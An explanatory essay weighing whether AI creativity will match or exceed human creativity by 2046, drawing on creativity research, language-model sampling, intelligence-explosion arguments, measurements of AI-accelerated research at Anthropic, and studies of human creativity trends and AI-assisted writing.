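# Will AI Outpace Human Creativity Within Twenty Years?

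## What does it mean for machines to outpace human creativity?

Creativity is the ability to produce things that are both new and good for their purpose. Psychologists study it in people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long tried to reproduce it in machines. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) notes that creativity, invention and discovery were among the aims listed in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, usually considered the start of AI. For decades the results were specialised programs that each drew pictures or composed music within a few styles. Language models, which are programs trained on text, now write stories, advertisements and product ideas on request. Since these appeared, some people have claimed that machines will match or exceed human creative ability within about twenty years, which, counted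 from 2026, means by the end of 2046.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether AI outpaces human creativity, because they have different comparisons in mind. In *Is AI more creative than humans?*, Isaacs (2026) interviewed two co-authors of a study at McMaster University, the surgeon Mohit Bhandari and the management professor Goran Calic, who had worked from the same data and written a definition of creativity together. Bhandari said humans are more creative, because language models at their best test at about the human average and stay close to what people have already thought. Calic said it depends on the output, and that AI is better than even the best humans where volume, memory or speed matters.

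### Creativity and its kinds

Most researchers define creativity as originality combined with effectiveness, the two parts given by Kim and Runco in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Both are required, so a page of random letters does not qualify because it is useless, and a copied sonnet does not because it is not original. Tests of creativity may not measure both. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns as unrelated in meaning as possible and scores the distances between them. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that this mainly measures novelty, and compares language models on the task with two programs that nobody would call creative. One draws words at random from a dictionary database, and the other has the scoring method built in and chooses words to get a high score.

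"New" can mean new to the person or new to history. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl is still creative. A language model trained on *Macbeth* cannot get the same credit, so for machines the safer test is whether anyone has had the idea before.

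Whether creative work counts as good depends on who judges it. Earlier research had identified 26 standards people use to judge creativity, such as usefulness, enjoyment and brand reputation. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, found that six language models, taken together, treated only 17 of them as important. The models' ratings of 1,103 ideas correlated only moderately with those of trained human judges (r = 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). A machine could therefore outperform people according to machine judges but not according to human ones. Information about a product's market and reputation also swayed the human judges. The fairest test is a blind comparison, in which human judges do not know whether a person or a machine made the work.

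Boden also divides creativity into three kinds:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** searches within an existing style or theory. A street artist who draws a new caricature every day in the same manner is exploring.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules of the style or theory. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

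Boden concedes that exploring and transforming are not sharply distinct, because any rule change, however small, allows something that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

Creativity can also be divided by how much the work matters to others. Everyday creativity is used in ordinary problem-solving, while eminent creativity produces work that changes a field. ASCD's *Fundamentals of Creativity* gives a fourth-grader's idea for a short story as an example of the everyday kind and the computer chip as an example of work that transforms history. Boden argues that most historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory rather than transformational. Even Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces he had opened in rarer moments of transformation. A machine could therefore do eminent work without ever changing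 the rules of a field.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token of existing text well. Further training on human ratings then pushes it towards answers that people prefer. To write, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after "A brick can serve as a" the model gives "doorstop" 60%, "paperweight" 30% and "drum" 10%. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "doorstop" every time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it writes "drum" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The program raises each one to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them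 to total 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "doorstop" rises to 78% and "drum" falls to 2%, while at 2, "doorstop" falls to 47% and "drum" rises to 19%.

A higher temperature can make a model more creative, but probably not without limit. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that random sampling and temperature raised word-distance scores for most of the models they tested, but reduced stability. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that a model's product ideas were still less varied than people's at a higher temperature. They attribute the gap to every session drawing on the same pooled distribution, whereas each person has a small, distinctive sample of human knowledge.

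### The claims inside "outpace"

Whether a machine outpaces human creativity depends on whether it is compared with a typical person, the best people or a whole group. In a hypothetical example, a town collects ideas for its empty railway station, ten from each of 100 residents and ten from each of 100 new sessions of one language model. Judges who do not know the source score each list out of 100. The median resident gets 50, the top ten residents all get more than 70, and the model gets 60 every time. The residents' 1,000 ideas include 400 different ones, compared with 40 among the model's 1,000, because nearly every session proposes a café and a climbing wall.

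A mayor who wants one decent list by tonight should ask the model, because its list is better than the median resident's. To get the best list, the mayor should find one of the top ten residents, and to get the widest choice, the mayor should ask the whole town.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. Several leading models beat the human average, but the top tenth of people beat every model. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its word lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

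Level is how creative a system is at a given time, and rate is how fast that is changing. "Outpace" literally refers to rate. If last year's version of the town's model scored 40, this year's scores 60, and the residents' scores haven't changed, the model was outpacing them even while it scored below the median resident. A fast rate doesn't guarantee that the model will reach the top ten, because gains can shrink. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports shrinking gains as models get larger. Newer versions can also score worse, as GPT-4-turbo did compared with the older GPT-4 in the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues.

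Whether machines outpace human creativity depends on which humans they are compared with. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a widely used performance scale with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" level above them that exceeds all humans. The word "skilled" matters because a model that writes better verse than the median member of the public may write worse verse than the median poet. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead measures general intelligence against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

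The answer can depend on which people machines are compared with. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* reports a calculation by David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, that present designs can at best reach a level somewhere between amateur and professional. If he is right, such machines could become more creative than most people but never surpass the best. Boden warns against declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the best human thought, since most people cannot match it either. The computer scientist Seymour Papert called this mistake "the superhuman human fallacy."

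**Individual capacity** is what one person or system can create, while **collective capacity** is what a whole population of them creates together. To measure both, Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, then sorted every idea by the area of fitness it addressed, the psychological need it met and the form it took. Within a single list, each new idea added about one new category, whether the list came from a person or the model. Across all the lists, the people covered 208 different combinations of area, need and form, and the model covered 89.

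The gap closed when the researchers gave each session a different ordinary character to write as, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The model then also reached 208. But newer models do not seem to be closing the gap without such help. In groups of ten, the first ideas from GPT-4o covered about nine categories on average and those from the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol about four, compared with fourteen for people.

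Using several different models may not reverse this loss of variety, which researchers call homogenization. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came on average from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, although answers to the same question will always resemble each other to some degree. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, but leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection applies less to the study by Deng and colleagues, in which the human participants answered the same question as the model.

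A machine can be far ahead of humans in one narrow field and have no ability in another. The artist Harold Cohen spent decades on AARON, a program that drew and coloured pictures in his studio's style. Boden quotes him as saying, "I am a first-class colorist. But AARON is a world-class colorist." Yet AARON could not write even a simple poem. There are many degrees of breadth between one field and all fields, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism that the percentile ladder overlooks them by sorting systems only into narrow and general.

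**Alone or with human direction.** Some of the striking computer images that Boden describes came from programs that altered their own rules at random, while a person picked the most pleasing results to breed from. The program supplied the novelty, but a person judged the value, which is half of the definition. Credit is also disputed in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that where people supervised a joint discovery, a sceptic can maintain that they made it themselves with AI as a tool. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels of autonomy for scientific work, the lowest being a program that performs only the calculations someone requests, and asks researchers to report autonomy separately from the importance of the discovery. The fitness study supports this separation, because the model lost to the crowd when left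 alone and drew level only after people gave it 99 different characters.

### What would count as a yes

For each main reading of the claim, the table gives an observation that would settle it in the machines' favour if it came by the end of 2046. A tie is enough for every reading except the rate reading, because the claim is that machines will match or exceed people.

| Reading | What would count as a yes |
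|---|---|
| Average person | In blind comparisons on a range of everyday tasks, human judges rate machine work at least as highly as the median adult's |
| Top tenth | The same result against the 90th percentile of people who practise the skill |
| Best person | Experts credit machines with work that changes a field, at least as often and as deeply as the work of its leading people |
| All people together | Equally large pools of people and machine sessions answer the same questions, and the machine pool holds at least as many different good ideas |
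| One field | Any result above holds in a single field, such as songwriting or chemistry |
| All fields | The same result holds across the arts, the sciences, invention and daily life |
| With human direction | People choose the problem and select among the results, and the new idea itself comes from the machine |
| Alone | People name only a broad area, and the machine chooses the problem, does the work and discards its own failures |
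| Faster rate | On one unchanged measure, taken repeatedly from 2026 to 2046, machine scores rise faster than human scores |

Some of these answers imply others. On a given task, a machine that matches the top tenth of people has also passed the median. But outperforming each individual doesn't imply outperforming the group, since a machine could write a better list than any resident of the town and still miss most of the town's ideas. Outpacing in the sense of rate of improvement is the easiest standard to meet, because a machine could start low, improve quickly for twenty years, and still finish behind people.

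The reading that compares machines with the best person is hard to judge by a fixed date, because fields can be slow to recognise the work that changes them. Boden's examples are Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. If a machine produces work that important in 2044, experts may not have recognised it by the end of 2046, so a "no" on that date would be weaker evidence than a "yes".

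## Why would machines improve faster than human minds?

Evolution takes many generations to change the human brain much, while engineers can replace a computer or a program within months. Three well-known writers have argued from this difference that machines will overtake people. They were writing about intelligence in general, so their arguments need an extra step to show the same for creativity.

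In 1965, the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the idea behind the later term "technological singularity". His argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and leaves open whether anyone can build one.

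*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares how fast evolution, people and machines can try things out. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because "the world acts as its own simulator" and a species tests a variation by living or dying with it. People can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as radically different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

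Imagining how an idea would turn out is a large part of creative work. A designer who imagines a two-legged chair falling over doesn't have to build it. But Vinge doubts that speed alone is enough. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever arrive at a human insight. In Boden's terms, speed should help most with exploratory creativity, where a longer search within a style or theory finds more, but it is less clear that speed helps anyone change the rules of that style or theory.

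In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* that genetic engineering could improve people but would take about 18 years to show any benefit, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. Twelve doublings fit into 18 years, so computers would be about 4,000 times as fast by the time the first engineered children grew up. Hawking also expected the feedback that Good described. Royston Ingram of Imperial College London quotes him as saying that full AI would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate". But greater speed does not increase creativity proportionally, and may not increase it at all.

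Applied to creativity, the argument has four premises:

1. Human ability rests on biology, which changes over generations.
2. Machine ability changes in months.
3. General gains in machine ability carry over to creativity.
4. Machines do not hit a ceiling below the human level.

### How much can human biology change in twenty years?

Breeders of animals and plants predict genetic change with the breeder's equation:

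R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the parents' average, weighted by family size, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

As an illustration, suppose that people average 100 on a creativity test, with a standard deviation of 15, and that heritability is 0.4. Suppose also that creative people have slightly larger families, so that parents average 101. S is then 1, and R is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points per generation. If a generation lasts 28 years, the average rises by about 0.3 points in twenty years, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If creative people had slightly smaller families instead, so that parents averaged 99, the average would fall by the same amount.

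Even very strong selection for IQ would produce almost no genetic change in adults by the end of 2046, because anyone aged twenty or over then will have been born by the end of 2026. If only the top tenth of IQ scorers had children, the parents would average about 126 and their children about 110, but those children would still have to grow up.

The equation leaves out schooling, tools and culture, which can change what people create much faster than genes can. Vinge himself thought that people working with computers might reach superhuman ability more easily than AI alone. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. So human creativity may still improve, even though the premise about biology is sound.

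### What follows if the human level stays fixed?

Suppose for now that human creativity stands still. Machines that improve at any steady rate would then eventually overtake it. If people score 100 on some fair measure of creativity and machines start at 60, machines that gain two points a year would draw level in twenty years. At one point a year, they would take forty years and miss the 2046 deadline.

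But the gains may shrink over time. Suppose machines start at 60 and gain three points in the first year, and each later gain is 90% of the one before. Even if they improve every year forever, their total gain can't exceed 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 points, so their score approaches 90 and never reaches 100. After five years they would be at 72, while machines gaining a steady two points a year would be at 70. After twenty years they would be at 86 and the steady ones at 100. So nobody can tell from fast early progress whether the gains will stay steady or shrink.

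The slowness of evolution does little to settle whether machines will overtake people. A sceptic can accept that human genes won't change by 2046 and that machines are improving quickly. The dispute is about whether those improvements extend to creativity and whether they continue past the human level.

### How fast are machines improving?

Computing power has the longest record of growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, splits that growth into three parts. Better hardware multiplies the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year, slightly slower than Hawking's doubling every 18 months. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together these have let developers increase the computation in the largest training runs about fourfold a year for a decade. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given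 result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the researchers round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

Spending may not keep growing at that rate. Even if it stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The mayor in the railway station example could then buy about a million lists of ideas for what one costs today, but the extra lists would add little if they kept repeating the same ideas.

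More computation doesn't bring a proportional gain in ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then growing effective compute tenfold each year adds only one step a year. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow linearly, exponentially, or somewhere in between.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability more directly, by combining many tests into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newer model a score of 167. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that Astra is a third more capable, but the rise is large for three and a half years.

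METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in METR's original results. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A model can therefore complete some long tasks but still often fail at much shorter ones.

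*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about seventeenfold growth a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year. The measure has since reached a limit, because when a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond the longest ones and METR has to extrapolate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. This limit of the test doesn't show whether the models are levelling off.

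### Do these gains carry over to creativity?

None of these is a measure of creativity. Computing power is only an input. The Epoch index mainly reflects tests with checkable answers. METR's tasks are mostly software jobs, which Metavert says METR favours because their success criteria are clear. A program that passes its tests counts as a success even if it copies a standard solution, so these tasks don't reward originality.

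General gains can spread to skills that developers did not target. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the score on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. The new model improved even on robot tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, but the uneven gains are a reason not to assume that creativity improves at the same rate as other skills.

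In the fitness study by Deng and colleagues, ideas from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol varied less across sessions than GPT-4o's. This may be because training rewards a model for finding the best answer. It is good for every session to give the same answer to a mathematics problem with one correct solution, but if a hundred people each want an original business idea, similar answers are less useful. Progress on questions with right answers could therefore leave variety unchanged or even reduce it.

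This evidence doesn't rule out transfer. Variety across sessions reflects collective capacity, so a model could produce better individual ideas even as its sessions become more alike. A stronger model might also be better at recognising which of its ideas are worth keeping. Researchers have to test creative work directly, because a general capability score could rise whether or not creative work improves.

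### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's argument gives a reason to expect machine progress to accelerate. Developers now use AI for much of the work of building AI, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved it. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

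These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five days, so the speed would only double. Commenters make a similar point in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa. One reports that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

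METR investigated the effect on overall progress during eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

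By one overall estimate, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration in that estimate. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders can't test those models. They also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most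 informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Even if the polls were accurate, a person who codes 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments, computers and colleagues.

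Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

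Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for a doubled pace of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written by a bot. In the filing Zinner quotes, the company bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. According to a document dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The August finding of no doubling is therefore out of date, but Anthropic's later finding is partly a forecast.

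Even a real doubling leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5. The total stays under 24 months however many generations there are, so on paper progress becomes infinite within two years. But if training and human decisions always take at least two months, the sequence becomes 12, 6, 3, 2, 2, 2, and progress settles at six generations a year. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of the first kind a strong assumption. They note that in finite systems frictions usually slow growth into an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows when that would happen to automated AI research.

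People still do an essential part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues find that humans set the higher-level research directions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response to METR from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI may still be contributing something creative, since a good experiment or a clever piece of code can be both new and useful. But the current speed-up is much stronger evidence of what machines can do with human direction than of what they can do alone.

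### Could machines level off below people?

Self-improvement affects when machines would overtake people more than whether they would. Machines that start with a score of 60 and gain one point a year reach 100 in forty years, or in twenty if AI doubles that pace. But if the gains shrink so that the score can never pass 90, doubling the pace only brings the machines close to 90 sooner. To get past 90, they would have to find a design without that limit.

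The human brain is a physical object, which is one reason to think a machine could be as creative as a person. Vinge reports general agreement at a 1992 workshop that minds can exist on non-biological substrates. These points make a permanent limit on the creativity of all possible machines less likely, but present machines could still have one. The limit David Cropley calculated, for instance, applies only to present designs.

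Vinge also described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believe, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress might then level off because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, leaving very powerful computers that never "wake up". Vinge expected this to happen in the early 2000s, if at all. Hardware has continued to improve since then, but limits on data, algorithms or the ability to judge original work could still make progress level off.

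METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major one that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. The conclusion also covers only a twentieth of the time until the end of 2046.

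## Is human creative capacity standing still?

If human creativity scores 100 and machine creativity starts at 60 and gains two points a year, machines catch up in twenty years only if the human score stays the same. They take forty years if it rises by one point a year, and sixteen if it falls by half a point a year. Human genes will hardly change by 2046, but what people learn from one another can change a great deal within a generation.

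### Culture and the collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that innovation depends less on individual genius than on how many people there are and how well they are connected. He calls such a network of minds a "collective brain". Most inventions combine or slightly improve existing ideas, so a person who can learn from more people has more to work with.

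Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary tribes. Each Genius has a one in ten chance of working out a certain invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend. Each Butterfly has a one in a thousand chance, but has ten friends. In both tribes, a person whose friend has the invention manages to learn it half the time. Let p be the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention. A tenth of them work it out alone, and each of the rest has a friend who knows it with probability p and passes it on half the time:

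p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p

This gives p = 0.18, so fewer than one Genius in five has the invention. Once the invention is common among the Butterflies, a person misses it only if all ten friends fail to pass it on. The chance of that is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so about 99.9% of Butterflies have the invention, even though each is a hundred times less inventive than a Genius.

The historical evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argues that the small, isolated population gradually lost skills such as making bone tools. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), by Krist Vaesen and colleagues, argues more generally that the archaeological record doesn't support a link between population and technology.

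Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea of a collective brain, but they also suggest that it needs variety as well as connections. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people build virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Robert Boyd found that groups whose members could all see each other's work tended to converge on the same solutions. Groups with fewer links explored more paths and developed more complex solutions.

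Intelligence test scores show how quickly culture and living conditions can change measured ability. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. IQ rose by nearly three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Over twenty years that is almost six points, about twenty times the genetic change in the earlier breeder's equation example. Likely causes include more schooling, better nutrition and less disease.

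The trend can also reverse. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the test scores of Norwegian men called up for military service rose for those born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had children can't explain it.

Higher IQ scores don't necessarily mean more creativity. When the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies in *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?* (2005), the average correlation between IQ and creativity test scores was only about 0.17, so differences in one account for about 3% of the differences in the other. The Flynn effect makes it plausible that human creativity could change a lot by 2046, but it doesn't show in which direction.

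### Is human creativity declining?

Kim also produced the most widely quoted evidence of decline. People taking the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking do tasks such as turning an unfinished shape into a picture, and earn points for qualities like originality and detail. In *The Creativity Crisis* (2011), Kim compared the samples the publisher used to set the tests' norms between 1966 and 2008, which covered 272,599 schoolchildren and adults. Creativity scores had fallen since 1990, most of all among children from kindergarten to third grade, even though IQ scores were still rising.

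Such comparisons across decades are difficult. The Torrance tests score originality by how rare a response is, and a drawing that was rare in 1984 may be common in 2008 because more children have seen the same films. In *Is There Really a Creativity Crisis?* (2021), Baptiste Barbot and Sameh Said-Metwaly argue that the evidence doesn't justify talk of a crisis. The evidence from finished work is also mixed. Emily Weinstein and colleagues (2014) compared art and stories by American teenagers from the early 1990s with work from 2006 to 2011. The later art was more sophisticated and less conventional, but the later stories were more conventional.

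Research in science and industry gives a different kind of evidence. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), split economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. By the time Bloom and colleagues studied it, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its original level. They estimate that research productivity across the whole American economy halves about every 13 years.

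The fall doesn't mean that researchers have become less creative, since earlier researchers may have found the easier ideas first. Its size also depends on what counts as one idea. Each doubling of a chip's transistor count adds as many transistors as the chip already had, so keeping percentage growth steady now means adding far more transistors than it did in 1971. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that productivity across the economy tends to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. On that view, the growth rate would fall even without a decline in ideas.

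If ideas are getting harder for people to find, they will get harder for machines to find too. A machine in 2046 will need to be better than one in 2026 to make discoveries at the same rate. Slower human progress therefore doesn't necessarily make people easier to overtake.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, looks for a decline in work that changes a field. It covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and measures whether later authors still cite a work's predecessors. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the work but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references, and the work's score is the average. For example, if five later papers cite only the work, three cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (5 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.2. Average scores for papers fell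 by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) think that much of this fall comes from faulty data. If a database is missing a paper's references, it can't show which later papers also cite them, so every later paper that cites the original counts as +1 and the original gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes old papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after they exclude these papers and use the data and measure their critics prefer.

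Even if the average has fallen, the amount of eminent work may not have. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total number grew enormously. That number is therefore more relevant than the average when comparing machines with the best human work.

None of this evidence establishes a general decline in human creativity. Most of it also predates language models, which may now be changing people's creativity faster than anything these studies measured.

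### What happens to people who use AI?

In an online experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write very short stories. One group wrote alone, another could get one story idea from a language model, and a third could get up to five. 600 judges then gave 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than those written without them.

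Writers have little reason to avoid this loss, because each gets a better story while readers in general have less variety to choose from. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who get better ratings with AI have an incentive to use it more, which could make stories as a whole less novel.

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that people are more creative when they work with AI, but disagree about how much. They mostly measure the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found an effect of g = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI does better than about 61% of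 people without it. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a larger review of 44 studies, found g = 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81), or better than about 71%, but reports possible publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often.

These averages hide large differences between groups:

| Comparison in Holzner and colleagues | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
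|---|---|---|
| Creativity with AI, everyone | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| Creativity with AI, laypeople | 0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Creativity with AI, academic participants | −0.06 | −0.48 to 0.37 |
| Creativity with AI, business participants | −0.02 | −0.58 to 0.54 |
| Variety of ideas with AI | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

Holzner and colleagues take the first four rows to mean that AI helps laypeople but not experts. The academic group is probably a poor test of this because many studies recruit students, but the larger review also found bigger gains among non-experts. So AI may raise the creativity of a typical person without doing much for the most creative people, which would leave eminent creativity roughly where it is. The effect also varied by task, with people who used AI doing better at inventing products (g = 0.74) but showing no clear gain in creative writing (g = 0.05).

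The overall gain is fragile, because removing any one of certain studies widens the confidence interval enough to include zero. The studies are also old by AI standards. People gained more from GPT-3.5 than from its successor, GPT-4, which had no clear effect, so the results do not suggest that better models help people more.

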